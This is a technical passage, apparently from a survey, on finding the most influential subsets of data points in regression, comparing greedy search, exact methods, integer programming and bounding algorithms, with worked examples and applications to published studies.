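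The first dataset records the compressive strength and eight features of 1,030 concrete samples. Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression and compared leverage-adjusted ranking with a greedy search that uses the same scores. The second dataset contains 3,254 artificial waveforms from two classes, each with 21 features. Here they used logistic regression and plain influence scores, and the target was the log-odds the model gives to the correct class.

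On both datasets, the greedy algorithm produced a larger average change and did better on a larger share of test points across the range of budgets. The linear regression experiments took less than 20 seconds and the logistic regression about two minutes. The waveform result shows that re-scoring can help even when the individual scores are only first-order approximations.

Hu and colleagues also built a dataset of 1,000 points with two clusters of 50 on opposite sides of the true regression surface. The two methods performed about equally well when removing fewer than 50 points, but the greedy algorithm was clearly better when removing more. After removing one whole cluster, it re-scored the remaining points using the fit without that cluster, while the original ranking still used scores from the full data.

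### A guarantee for two points

Hu and colleagues also prove that the greedy algorithm can succeed where leverage-adjusted ranking fails because of cancellation. As in their earlier theorems, only two points deviate from a perfect fit. Removing either one alone moves the target in the desired direction, but removing both moves it less than removing the better one alone. In this setting, the greedy algorithm finds the most influential set of at most two points, provided that this set contains the most influential single point.

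The proof depends on the scores in the second round. After the algorithm removes the best single point, the exact score of any other point is the effect of removing both minus the effect of removing the first alone. The point with the highest score is therefore the best partner for the first. If no score is positive, no partner improves on removing the first point alone, and the algorithm stops.

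This argument applies to any least-squares regression, even without cancellation or nearly perfect data. A greedy search with exact scores finds the best pair if that pair contains the best single point. By the same reasoning, if the best set of each size contains the best set one point smaller, the greedy algorithm finds all of them, apart from ties. Hu and colleagues limit their theorem to two points because it is unclear how to define cancellation for larger sets, and because they expected a proof to require comparing an exponentially growing number of subsets.

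The five-point regression from earlier sections shows both the benefit and the limit of the adaptive greedy algorithm. Suppose we want to lower the prediction at *x* = 3 by removing two points. The algorithm first removes the point at *x* = 10, the best single point to remove. The score of the point at *x* = 1 then becomes negative, so the algorithm removes the point at *x* = 3 instead. The prediction falls by 2.74, compared with 2.27 for leverage-adjusted ranking. But the best pair to remove is *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, which the algorithm cannot find because it never puts the point at *x* = 10 back.

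## When the greedy algorithm picks the wrong set

The greedy algorithm never puts a removed point back, so its set of size *k* + 1 always contains its set of size *k*. The most influential sets can be non-nested, meaning that the best set of size *k* + 1 does not contain the best set of size *k*. When this happens, no search that only adds points to the removed set can find both.

If the best sets for different budgets are nested, the greedy algorithm with exact scores finds all of them, apart from ties. Otherwise, it picks the wrong set for at least one budget.

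### Five points that defeat the greedy search

We fit a line through the origin to these five points and want to lower its slope, which is 0.8. Points B and C are identical.

| Point | *x* | *y* | Residual | *x* × residual | *x*² | Removal effect alone | Further effect once A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.217 | – |
| B | 3 | 3.4 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.354 |
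| C | 3 | 3.4 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.354 |
| D | 2 | −2.4 | −4 | −8 | 4 | −0.400 | −0.375 |
| E | 1 | −2.2 | −3 | −3 | 1 | −0.130 | −0.126 |

A is the best single point to remove, by a small margin over B and C, so the greedy algorithm removes A first and then B. The one-coefficient formula gives the effect of removing this pair as the sum of *x* × residual over the removed points (8) divided by the sum of *x*² over the kept points (14). The slope falls by 0.57, to 0.23.

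Removing B and C instead gives 6/6, so the slope falls by 1 to −0.2. Their numerator is smaller, but together they supply 18 of the 24 units of *x*², so removing both leaves only 6 in the denominator. If either point remains, the slope changes little.

The algorithm removes C third, and the slope drops to −1.4. A, B and C are the best three points to remove, so the greedy answer is right for one and three removals and wrong only for two. But an analyst using the greedy algorithm would report a stability of three instead of two. The exact method for one-coefficient regressions, covered in the next section, finds B and C.

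Konrad and Kuschnig give another five-point example, in which the best three points to remove are the leftmost three. A fourth point has a larger effect alone than any of these, so the greedy algorithm removes it first and cannot put it back.

### Diminishing returns and the missing guarantee

Greedy algorithms have a well-known guarantee for problems with diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Let f(S) be the value of a set *S*. The function is submodular if adding a point *i* to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set *T* that contains *S*:

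f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T).

In 1978 George Nemhauser and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value if *f* is submodular (has diminishing returns), is zero for the empty set and never falls when a point is added. Adding all *k* points of the best set to the current set would close the remaining gap to the best value. Because returns diminish, the points' separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one point would close 1/*k* of it or more. The greedy algorithm picks the point with the largest gain, so each round closes at least that share. After *k* rounds, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^k of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e.

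This argument can fail for removal effects in the first round. In the five-point example, the best pair has an effect of 1, so the argument requires some single point to have an effect of at least 0.5, but the largest is 0.217. Returns increase rather than diminish, since removing C lowers the slope by 0.2 on the full data, by 0.8 after B is removed, and by 1.63 after both A and B are removed. The greedy pair achieves 57 per cent of the best effect, less than the guarantee would require.

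The greedy algorithm's share of the best possible effect can be much smaller. Hu and colleagues point out that in their two-cluster setting, where amplification causes leverage-adjusted ranking to fail, the greedy algorithm also fails because its first choice comes from the wrong cluster. It makes the same mistake as the rankings in the earlier example of two clusters of ten identical points each, with leverages of 0.09 and 0.001, if the cross-leverages between the clusters are zero. Removing points from the second cluster then leaves the scores in the first unchanged, so the algorithm removes the whole second cluster, for an effect of about 20 instead of 100. If the leverages in the first cluster were 0.0999, the best effect would be 10,000 and the greedy one would still be about 20. The greedy algorithm therefore can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the best effect for every dataset.

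Hu and colleagues also argue that submodularity is unlikely in general, using the second-order approximation. In the notation used so far, this approximation adds the term a_i h_ij r_j to the sum of the influence scores for every *i* and *j* in the removed set. It has diminishing returns only if

h_ij (a_i r_j + a_j r_i) ≤ 0

for every two different points. If the residuals are independent and symmetric around zero, any one pair meets this condition with probability one half. Splitting the data into *n*/2 separate pairs shows that the chance of all of them meeting it is at most (1/2)^{n/2}, which is below one in a thousand for 20 points.

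This argument is only suggestive for the true removal effect, because the approximation leaves out higher-order terms, which can be large for influential sets, and because least-squares residuals are not fully independent. The examples above prove that the true effect is not always submodular, but they don't show how often it is far from submodular on real data.

### When removal changes the spread of the data

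Moitra and Rohatgi tested a greedy search that re-scores the points with influence scores rather than exact effects. They compared it with a version of NetApprox, which tries many possible values for the other coefficients instead of building up a set.

Moitra and Rohatgi's first dataset has 1,000 points, two explanatory variables and no intercept. In a small subpopulation, the first variable is close to −1 and the outcome equals the first variable. For all other points, the first variable is 0 and the outcome is noise. Removing the subpopulation is always enough to overturn the positive coefficient on the first variable. They varied the subpopulation's size from 10 to 500 points. When the subpopulation was small, the greedy upper bound on the stability was 30 times as large as the one from NetApprox.

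All the spread in the first variable comes from the subpopulation, so these points alone determine its coefficient. Their residuals are very small because the regression can fit them almost perfectly. If half of them are removed, the other half still give nearly the same coefficient. Exact scores would help little, because removing any single point has a tiny effect until almost the whole group is gone.

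After the last member is removed, the first variable is 0 for every remaining point, so the data no longer determine its coefficient. The formal definition of stability counts this as a reversal, but an analyst who requires a unique fit would not, so the factor of 30 depends partly on the definition.

A similar problem appears in real data on house values in 506 Boston-area census tracts. Moitra and Rohatgi regressed median house value on zn, the percentage of residential land zoned for large lots, and crim, the crime rate per person. The greedy search removed 90 per cent of the tracts before the coefficient on zn changed sign, while NetApprox needed to remove only 27 per cent.

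In 73 per cent of the tracts, zn is zero. NetApprox removed exactly the other 27 per cent, all of which have very low crime rates. Because the regression has no intercept and house values are always positive, each of these tracts supports a positive coefficient on zn, and if only some are removed, the rest still do. Removing them all leaves zn at zero in every remaining tract, so the data cannot determine the coefficient, as in the artificial example.

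The greedy search did much better when the controls were the average number of rooms and access to highways. Both methods then found sets of about 8 per cent of the tracts. Across all 156 ordered pairs of explanatory variables, NetApprox found much smaller sets than the greedy search for some regressions and never found much larger ones.

A third example shows that the greedy search can fail even if the remaining data still determine every coefficient. Moitra and Rohatgi generated 1,000 points with two negatively correlated explanatory variables and added 30 outliers that make the first coefficient positive. They then added one distant point, exactly on the fitted plane, which eliminates the correlation between the variables. While this point is present, the scores of the 30 outliers have the wrong sign, so removing one of them seems to raise the coefficient. Their scores change sign once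 the distant point is removed. But that point has zero residual, so removing it alone does not change the coefficients, and the greedy search does not pick it first. The greedy search removed 97 points, while NetApprox removed the equivalent of about 16.7, counting partial removals.

### Three ways to judge the result

Huang and colleagues were more favourable to the greedy algorithm. They could construct artificial datasets on which it fails, but they found no realistic dataset on which the version with exact scores does. Their ill-conditioned test is based on an example by Moitra and Rohatgi in which the small group lies exactly on the fitted line. The greedy search succeeds on the noisier version, in which the group lies off the line.

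The two papers also define failure differently. For Huang and colleagues, a method fails if it does not detect a reversal that is possible by removing at most 1 per cent of the data. They argue that an analyst who can overturn a result by dropping 3 points out of 10,000 would be about as worried as one who needs to drop only 2. A stricter test is whether the method achieves the largest possible effect for its budget, and the strictest is whether it finds the exact set. The same greedy search can pass one test and fail another, as the five-point example shows.

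| Criterion | Greedy search with two removals | Greedy search with three removals |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a possible reversal | No | Yes |
| Share of the largest effect | 57% | 100% |
| Finds the exact set | No, one of the two points is wrong | Yes |

The greedy algorithm fails for the Boston regression on zn and crim only under the stricter tests. Moitra and Rohatgi proved that overturning the regression's result requires removing at least 8 per cent of the data, so a greedy search is correct if it reports that no set of 1 per cent can do so. But an analyst who took the 90 per cent figure as the stability would greatly overstate how robust the result is.

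Konrad and Kuschnig measured performance on the two stricter criteria for regressions with one coefficient, where they could compute the exact answer. In simulations with up to 50 points and three removals, the greedy search sometimes returned a set whose effect was smaller than the largest possible. In 30 benchmark datasets, including data on wine quality, incomes and house prices, non-nesting usually lasted for only a few values of *k*, as in the five-point example. The greedy effect also usually stayed close to the largest one. A microcredit trial in Mongolia was an exception, where the gap persisted as more points were removed.

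The greedy algorithm can match the effect of the most influential set more easily than it can find the exact set, because many different sets can have nearly the same effect. Replacing one household in the set with a similar one may barely change the estimate, but the result no longer counts as the correct set.

Finding any set of points whose removal reverses a conclusion is enough to show that the conclusion is fragile. But an analyst who plans to check particular records for errors needs the most influential set, or at least a list of alternative sets with similar effects.

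### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to return each removed point in turn after the greedy search flips the sign, and check whether the sign stays flipped. In the five-point example, returning A after all three removals raises the slope from −1.4 to only −0.2, so removing A was unnecessary and the estimated stability falls to two. The analyst can also try swaps, returning one removed point and removing a different one. Replacing A with C in the greedy pair gives the best pair.

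The analyst can also run the search several times, each time from a different first point. Starting from B, the algorithm chooses C next and finds the best pair. The analyst can instead test every pair and start from the best one, or treat a cluster of similar points as a single unit and score its removal with the set formula.

Hu and colleagues suggest maximising the second-order approximation directly. Choosing which points to remove becomes a quadratic optimisation problem in which each point has a weight of 0 or 1. Relaxing the problem allows weights in between, with a total of at most *k*, so that projected gradient descent can improve them in small steps. This method accounts for pairwise interactions from the start, but it may find only a local optimum.

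The next table shows the results of applying each repair to the five points and to the two clusters with leverages of 0.09 and 0.001. It also gives the approximate number of multiplications each repair needs for least squares, in addition to the original fit.

| Repair | Cost | Five points, two removals | Two clusters, ten removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return unnecessary points | kd² per pass | Reduces three removals to two | No help |
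| Swap single points | knd per pass | Finds B and C | Stays with the wrong cluster |
| Use *m* different starting points | mknd | Finds B and C when starting from B | Returns to the wrong cluster |
| Test all pairs first | n²d/2 | Finds B and C | Starts in the wrong cluster |
| Score whole clusters | Cost of clustering, plus the set formula for each cluster | Finds B and C | Finds the right cluster |
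| Second-order approximation with relaxation | nd per gradient step | Chooses A and one of B and C | Chooses the wrong cluster |

A pass of swaps takes about as much computation as the greedy search. In the earlier example with 75,000 points, that is roughly 3 billion multiplications, compared with 140 billion to test all pairs.

Most of the repairs fail on the two clusters because the first cluster's scores overtake the second's only after three of the first cluster's members are removed. Before any removals, the exact scores are about 1.1 in the first cluster and 2.0 in the second. Starting with one point or one pair therefore isn't enough. Swapping a single point between the clusters lowers the total effect, so the search rejects the swap.

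The second-order approximation fails on both examples because it leaves out too much of the amplification. It estimates an effect of 0.47 for the greedy pair and 0.44 for the best pair, while the true effects are 0.57 and 1. Adding the third-order term would rank the pairs correctly, but the problem would no longer be quadratic.

These two examples show how the repairs work but don't establish how often they would help with real data. The seven methods that Huang and colleagues compared include none of the repairs, and Hu and colleagues proposed the second-order method without testing it. Clustering has a longer history in outlier detection. Huang and colleagues cite a 1984 algorithm by Brian Gray and Robert Ling that uses cross-leverages to look for influential groups.

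Returning points and swapping them are sensible first steps because they take little computation and the analyst keeps a change only if it improves the result. For clusters, the analyst can test groups already apparent in the data, such as all tracts with zn above zero. If removing such a group leaves a coefficient undetermined, the analyst should report that the estimate depends entirely on that group, not that the coefficient's sign has flipped.

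## Cases in which the exact answer can be computed

Repairs can improve a greedy search, but they cannot show that its answer is the best one. For a few common kinds of analysis, we can find the most influential set exactly in about the time it takes to sort the data.

### A difference between two group means

In a simple experiment, the estimated effect is the mean outcome of the treated group minus the mean outcome of the control group. A regression of the outcome on an intercept and a treatment variable, coded 1 for treated and 0 for control, gives the same number. Suppose the treated outcomes are 9, 5, 4 and 2, and the control outcomes are 0, 4, 5 and 3. The means are 5 and 3, so the estimated effect is +2.

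To lower the effect as far as possible with *k* deletions, we try every way of dividing the deletions between the groups. For each *j* from 0 to *k*, we delete the *j* highest treated outcomes and the *k* − *j* lowest control outcomes. We then keep the *j* that gives the lowest difference. With *k* = 2, there are three possibilities:

| Deleted from treated | Deleted from control | Treated mean | Control mean | Difference |
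|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0, 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 3.67 | 4 | −0.33 |
| 9, 5 | – | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Deleting one outcome from each group is the only choice that makes the effect negative.

To see that this method is exact, suppose the best set contains *j* treated outcomes. The number of treated outcomes that remain is then fixed, so deleting the *j* highest makes their mean as low as possible. Likewise, deleting the *k* − *j* lowest control outcomes makes the control mean as high as possible. Neither choice affects the other group's mean, so no set with *j* treated outcomes can do better than the one the method tries. The method tries every *j* that leaves at least one member in each group.

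The greedy algorithm can fail even here. For example, if the treated outcomes are 10, 10 and 0 and the control outcomes are −2, 4 and 4, the effect is 4.67. Deleting the −2 lowers the effect by 2, while deleting one 10 lowers it by only 1.67. The greedy algorithm deletes the −2 first and then one 10, which leaves an effect of 1. Deleting both 10s instead brings the effect to −2, and the exact method finds this pair because it also tries *j* = 2.

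Freund and Hopkins gave this method for computing stability in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) and proved that it takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. After sorting each group and storing running totals, a computer can check each split with a few operations. A binary search then finds the smallest *k* that reverses the sign. This search is valid because, once the treated mean is no higher than the control mean, deleting the highest remaining treated outcome cannot raise the treated mean and so preserves the reversal. On a laptop, the method computed stability for seven microcredit trials, the largest with 16,560 households, in less than a second in total.

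Freund and Hopkins extended the method to difference-in-differences, a design that measures everyone before and after a treatment and compares the changes in the two groups. The estimate is the mean change among the treated minus the mean change among the untreated. If deleting a person removes both of that person's measurements, we can treat each person's change as a single outcome and proceed as before. In David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage and fast-food employment, which has 384 pairs of observations, exactly ten pairs must be deleted to change the sign of the estimate.

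Both methods require the target to be a difference of means. They do not find the smallest set that removes statistical significance, because significance also depends on the standard error, which varies with the spread of the remaining outcomes. They also do not apply when the regression includes control variables, because the best person to delete then depends on more than outcome and treatment group.

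### One coefficient and a numerical variable

For a line through the origin, sorting is still enough to find the stability. The slope is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², so it has the same sign as the sum of *xy*. To flip a positive slope with the fewest deletions, we delete points in decreasing order of *xy* until the remaining sum is zero or less.

For the points A to E from the previous section, the products are 5.8, 10.2, 10.2, −4.8 and −2.2, which add up to 19.2. Deleting B and C reduces the sum to −1.2, so the stability is two, whereas the greedy algorithm returned three.

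Finding the largest possible effect for a given *k* is harder. Let w_i = x_i r_i and c_i = x_i², and let *T* be the sum of c_i over all the data. The removal effect given earlier is then (Σ w_i) / (*T* − Σ c_i), where both sums are over the removed points. Removing a point can raise the effect by increasing the numerator or by reducing the denominator, so choosing the best set requires weighing these two contributions against each other.

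Konrad and Kuschnig handle this trade-off by guessing the size of the effect, η, and using the guess as an exchange rate between the two contributions:

1. Start with a guess for η, such as 0.
2. Give each point the score w_i + η c_i.
3. Select the *k* points with the highest scores.
4. Set η to the removal effect of the selected set, calculated from the ratio.
5. Stop if the selected set is the same as last time. Otherwise, return to step 2.

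The table shows the algorithm on points A to E with *k* = 2. The values of w are 5, 3, 3, −8 and −3, the values of c are 1, 9, 9, 4 and 1, and *T* is 24.

| η | Score of A | Score of B and of C | Score of D | Score of E | Selected set | New η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | −8 | −3 | A, B | 8/14 = 0.571 |
| 0.571 | 5.57 | 8.14 | −5.71 | −2.43 | B, C | 6/6 = 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | −4 | −2 | B, C | 1 |

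In the first round, η is zero, so the scores don't depend on the denominator and the algorithm makes the same choice as the greedy search. A guess of 0.571 for η is enough to rank B and C, the best pair, above A.

### Why the algorithm reaches the optimum

Write *W* for a set's numerator and *G* for its denominator, and assume that *G* is positive for every set of size *k*. A set has an effect larger than η exactly when *W* − η*G* is positive. Substituting the definitions gives

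W − ηG = (sum of w_i + η c_i over the set) − ηT.

The last term is the same for every set, so the *k* points with the highest scores maximise the whole expression. Each round therefore tests whether any set has an effect above η.

After the first update, η is the effect of an actual set, and *W* − η*G* is zero for that set, so the maximum of *W* − η*G* is at least zero. If the maximum is positive, the newly selected set has an effect above η, and η rises. If it is zero, no set has an effect above η, so the current set is optimal. Because η rises with each further update and there are finitely many sets, the algorithm eventually stops at the optimum, whatever the starting guess.

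The method predates this application. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) credits John Isbell and William Marlow with applying it to ratios of linear functions, and Werner Dinkelbach with extending it to other ratios. The paper also describes it as a form of Newton's method. The maximum of *W* − η*G* is a function of η that falls as η grows, and each update moves η to the point where the function's tangent at the current η reaches zero.

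Konrad and Kuschnig prove a very weak bound on the number of rounds. It is one more than the number of different effects that sets of size *k* can have, which could be 17 trillion for ten points out of a hundred. A much better bound follows from the fact that each score is a straight line in η. Two lines cross at most once, so as η rises, the ranking of *n* points can change at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 times, or 4,950 times for a hundred points. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *An Accelerated Newton–Dinkelbach Method*, prove that a variant of the method needs only on the order of *n* log *n* rounds for problems of this type. In each round, the variant tries a step twice as long as the ordinary one and falls back on the ordinary step if the longer one goes too far.

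### Running times and variations

In Konrad and Kuschnig's simulated regressions with up to a million points, the algorithm took a median of three rounds and never more than six. Each round takes O(n) time, since selecting the *k* highest scores does not require sorting the full list. The median running time on a single processor thread was under 200 milliseconds with a million points and 100,000 removals, and about fifteen minutes with a billion points and 100 million removals. An extreme starting guess of 10^18 added only one round.

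The greedy search sometimes failed to match exhaustive search in the small simulations mentioned earlier, but the algorithm matched it in every one of more than 10,000 runs for each type of data.

The selection step is easy to adapt. If the budget is "at most *k*" rather than exactly *k*, we select only points with positive scores, up to *k*. If the unit of removal is a household with several rows, we add up w and c within each household and score the households. The proof still holds in both cases because the selection maximises *W* − *ηG* over the permitted sets. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest similar changes for deleting blocks of consecutive observations or balancing deletions between groups.

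To find the largest effect for every *k* up to some limit, an analyst can start each run from the previous value of η. In the reported applications to real data, this kept the number of rounds to four or fewer, and the search took less time than fitting the original model.

One application used 5,749 pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity. A pretrained language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a regression with one coefficient predicted the rating from how closely the two lists matched. The target was the predicted similarity of one pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two nearly identical headlines about Mitt Romney choosing Paul Ryan as his running mate, the prediction was 0.81, and raising it above 1 required deleting 2,545 pairs from the training data. For two moderately similar sentences about a cancer drug, the prediction was 0.58, and raising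 it above 1 required deleting 4,211 pairs.

The deletions amount to 44 and 73 per cent of the data, which Konrad and Kuschnig describe as substantial sensitivity. In an audit concerned with deletions of about 1 per cent, both predictions would count as very stable. The example is more useful for showing how large a problem can be solved exactly, since exhaustive search could never have established these numbers.

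### What changes when the whole model is refitted

For a regression with an intercept or other controls, the algorithm uses the residuals from regressing *x* and *y* on the controls. The ratio is exact only while these residuals stay fixed, and refitting the whole model changes them.

With treated outcomes of 10 and 2 and control outcomes of 1 and 1, the effect is 6 − 1 = 5. Deleting the 10 lowers it to 2 − 1 = 1, a change of 4. In the ratio, the treatment variable minus its mean is 0.5 for the treated and −0.5 for the controls, and the residual of the deleted outcome is 4. The ratio therefore gives 0.5 × 4/0.75 = 2.67, a third less than the actual change.

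The set formula that Konrad and Kuschnig derived for regressions with several coefficients explains the difference. It implies that the exact effect is also a ratio of this form, but with *x* values residualised by a regression on the kept rows alone. In the example, the deletion lowers the treatment variable's mean from 1/2 to 1/3. The deleted point's residualised value and the denominator both become 2/3, and the ratio gives the correct answer of 4. But the residualised *x* values now depend on which rows we delete, so points no longer have fixed values of w and c, and selecting the highest scores no longer guarantees the best set.

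For a single deletion, the gap depends on the point's leverage, which is the sum of *q*, its leverage in a regression on the controls alone, and *p*, the part that comes from the variable of interest. The exact effect is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* − *q*) times the fixed-input ratio. In the example, *p* and *q* are both 0.25, so the exact effect is 1.5 times as large. If the intercept is the only control, *q* is 1/*n* and the gap is usually negligible in a large sample, unless *p* is close to 1.

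For a set, the gap also depends on what share of each group we delete. In a trial with 500 people in each group, deleting ten treated people has an effect about 1 per cent larger than the ratio gives. The gap is larger for small groups with their own dummy variables. If a country has five rows and its own dummy, *q* is 0.2 for each row, and deleting one row has an effect at least 25 per cent larger than the ratio gives.

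Konrad and Kuschnig state in their abstract that the method finds the global optimum for average treatment effects in randomized experiments. But their theorem proves this only for fixed inputs, and a comparison of two groups includes an intercept. The ratio can rank two nearly tied sets in the wrong order. For a treated group and a control group without other variables, the difference-in-means method takes the refit into account and is just as fast. In other regressions, the algorithm is still a good way to find a candidate set, but the analyst should refit the full model without that set and report the resulting change.

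### Flexible controls

Konrad and Kuschnig also prove a theorem for partial linear models, in which the outcome depends on *x* through a single coefficient and on the controls through an unknown function. The analyst trains machine-learning models to predict both *x* and the outcome from the controls, then regresses one set of prediction errors on the other. Because the predictions are imperfect, the search could pick points that seem influential only because of those errors.

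For a fixed *k*, the theorem gives conditions under which this problem disappears as the sample grows. The prediction errors must shrink fast enough that they barely change the w of any small set, and the denominator must converge. The largest effect that the search finds, multiplied by *n*, then approaches the largest effect under a first-order approximation that uses the true functions. For the search to also find the right set of points, the best set's effect must exceed the second-best set's by more than the remaining error.

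Simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 points showed the same difference. Konrad and Kuschnig planted two influential groups of three points each. The estimated effects were close to the true ones throughout. The algorithm reliably recovered the planted groups, but it selected points much less accurately when the set size required choosing among ordinary points with similar scores.

The theorem is reassuring about the machine-learning step, but it does not close the gap described above. It defines a deletion as removing points from the final regression without retraining the prediction models. In the limit it describes, the effects of individual deletions add up, so a one-pass ranking would also find the most influential set. Masking and amplification occur only in finite samples, which is where an exact search has an advantage over a ranking.

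### Integer programming for several coefficients

With several coefficients and a full refit, an analyst can give the problem to a general-purpose optimisation solver. Freund and Hopkins write it as follows. Each point has a variable z_i, which is 1 if we keep the point and 0 if we delete it. The coefficients θ are variables too. The solver maximises the number of kept points subject to two kinds of constraint:

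- For each explanatory variable, the sum of z_i × (value of the variable) × (residual under θ) is zero. This makes θ the least-squares fit to the kept points.
- The target coefficient is zero or negative.

The residual contains θ, so the first kind of constraint includes products of z_i and the coefficients. These products make the program bilinear, so standard linear methods cannot solve it directly.

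The solver, a commercial program called Gurobi, replaces each product with a range. If a coefficient θ lies between L and U, its product with z_i lies between z_i L and z_i U, and also between θ − (1 − z_i)U and θ − (1 − z_i)L. These limits are linear, so the solver can quickly compute the largest number of points that any solution within them could keep. It then divides the range of the coefficients into smaller pieces, which tightens the limits, and discards any piece that cannot improve on the best solution found so far. When no pieces are left, the best solution found is optimal. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of coefficients, since halving the range of each of ten coefficients creates 1,024 pieces.

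Freund and Hopkins found that the solver reaches good solutions much sooner on the fractional version of the problem, which allows points to be partly removed, so it helps to start there. They then deleted every point with a weight below 1 and refitted the model to check that the sign had changed. The rounded solution can also serve as a warm start for the whole-point program.

Freund and Hopkins tried this on a regression with 504 rows and 48 coefficients, from a study of how the end of Jim Crow affected the incarceration of Black people in the American South. Rounding the fractional solution gave a set of 28 rows within seconds, while the whole-point program without a warm start took more than 30 minutes to find a set of 187. They found no case in which starting the whole-point program from the rounded solution improved on that solution.

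The original study, by Nicholas Eubank and Adriane Fresh, reported that overturning the result would require deleting at least 19 per cent of the data. They based this on one-pass ranking, which can only give an upper bound on the share needed. The 28 rows are less than 6 per cent of the data.

The next table compares the solver with the greedy algorithm. The "Proved minimum" column gives the number of deletions the solver proved necessary.

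| Data | Rows | Coefficients | Greedy set | Solver's set | Proved minimum | Solver time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated line with intercept | 100 | 2 | 63 | 63 | 63 | Under 1 |
| Minimum wage | 384 pairs | 4 | – | 10 | 6 | 1,950 |
| Simulated, four variables | 1,000 | 4 | 409 | 409 | None | 61 |
| Incarceration | 504 | 48 | 29 | 28 | None | 9 |
| Political freedom and reported GDP growth | 3,895 | 211 | 110 | 110 | None | 243 |

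The solver's sets are the same size as the greedy ones or slightly smaller. Its main advantage is that it can prove a set optimal, which it did mostly for regressions with two coefficients. On 156 such regressions with the Boston housing data, it brought the upper and lower bounds to within 1 per cent of each other in more than 90 per cent of cases, and the whole batch took about eight minutes. Freund and Hopkins usually stopped the solver after less than ten seconds of solving, so longer runs might prove more sets optimal. But on the minimum-wage data, the solver failed to settle a problem in half an hour that their exact method solves in under a second.

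Solver output also needs checking. On data from a Mexican microcredit trial, Gurobi returned a wrong answer to the fractional problem and marked it as optimal until Freund and Hopkins added another constraint. On the ill-conditioned data of Huang and colleagues, deleting ten points is enough, but the whole-point program deleted 1,001 of the 1,010 points when run without a warm start.

The simulated regression with four variables is the clearest example of the solver stalling. Its variables are independent and normally distributed, the data contain no planted outliers, and the noise is no larger than each variable's contribution to the outcome. The smallest set known to flip the sign when deleted contains 409 of the 1,000 points, but after a minute the solver could not rule out that deleting a single point would be enough.

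## Proving that no small set would change the result

If deleting 409 points from that simulated regression flips the sign, its stability is at most 409. To show that it is at least 100, we need to prove that no set of 99 points flips the sign when deleted.

A search that finds no damaging set doesn't rule out one among the sets it skipped, but published work has sometimes treated a search result as proof of robustness. Luis Martinez compared reported GDP with the brightness of each country at night to test whether autocracies overstate their economic growth. He reported that one-pass ranking had to remove at least 5 per cent of his 3,895 observations to change the result, and that further heuristic tests suggested 1 per cent would not be enough. Freund and Hopkins flipped the sign by deleting 2.8 per cent. The 5 per cent figure was only an upper bound on the smallest share whose removal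 would change the result. A claim of robustness needs a lower bound, which requires proving that no set below a given size can change the result.

### A linear program for fixed coefficients

Moitra and Rohatgi give two algorithms for fractional stability, the version that allows points to be partly removed. Both use the fact that the problem becomes easy once we fix all the coefficients.

Suppose we set the target coefficient to zero and choose values for the others. Every point's residual is then known, so the least-squares conditions from earlier (for each variable, the weighted sum of residual times variable is zero) are linear in the weights. Finding the weights with the largest total is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

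In the five-point regression from the first section, the target is the slope and the only other coefficient is the intercept. A flat line at height 5 has residuals of 3, 1, −1, −5 and 10. The smallest removal that makes this line the least-squares fit is 0.83 of the point at *x* = 10 and 0.07 of the point at *x* = 4, a total of 0.90. For flat lines at heights 4 and 6, the totals are 1.68 and 1.81. The total is smallest at height 4.93, where it equals the fractional stability of 0.83.

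### NetApprox and the upper bound

NetApprox solves this linear program for a finite grid of coefficient values and returns the smallest total. Each solution is a set of weights that brings the target to zero, so the result is an upper bound on the true minimum for any dataset. With a grid of heights 4, 5 and 6, the bound would be 0.90.

A finite grid can be enough even though the coefficients can take any value. Multiplying all the residuals by the same number doesn't change the linear program, so we can scale every list of residuals to length 1. The scaled lists lie on a sphere of at most *d* dimensions, and a finite number of grid points can come close to every point on it.

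Moitra and Rohatgi assume strong anti-concentration to guarantee that the upper bound is also close to the true stability. This means that, for every linear combination of the explanatory variables and the outcome, at most ε*n* points have an absolute value smaller than δ times the combination's root mean square. NetApprox then overestimates the stability by at most 3ε*n* + 1, and it solves on the order of (√d/(εδ²))^d linear programs.

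The guarantee requires too much computation to use. For jointly normal data, Moitra and Rohatgi prove that the assumption holds with δ = ε/4. With two coefficients and ε = 1 per cent, the grid in their proof can have about 2 × 10^15 points. In their experiments they tried between 100 and 1,000 random grid points instead, so the upper bounds are valid but have no guaranteed accuracy. The assumption fails for variables that are zero for most data points, such as the zoning variable zn in the Boston data.

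### PartitionAndApprox and the lower bound

A lower bound has to account for all possible coefficient values. PartitionAndApprox does this by dividing the space of coefficients into regions:

1. Cut the space wherever some point's residual is zero, so that no residual changes sign within a region.
2. Cut it further so that most residuals vary by a factor of at most about 1 + ε within a region. To limit the number of regions, make these cuts only for a random sample of the points.
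3. In each region, replace each unknown weight with a new unknown, the weight times the residual. The least-squares conditions are linear in these products, and a weight between 0 and 1 corresponds to a product between zero and the residual.
4. To recover the weights, divide each product by the residual at one fixed place in the region, which is nearly correct everywhere in it. This makes the total weight linear too, so a linear program can maximise it.
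5. Take the best result over all regions.

This algorithm needs a weaker assumption than NetApprox, namely that no choice of coefficients leaves more than ε*n* points with residuals below δ times the root mean square residual of the original fit. Adding a little random noise to the outcomes ensures this, and the algorithm reports a failure if it detects a violation. Otherwise, its estimate is within 12ε*n* + 1 of the fractional stability with high probability, and subtracting that error gives a lower bound. The running time grows roughly as n^{d+O(1)}, where n^d is a trillion for 1,000 points and four coefficients.

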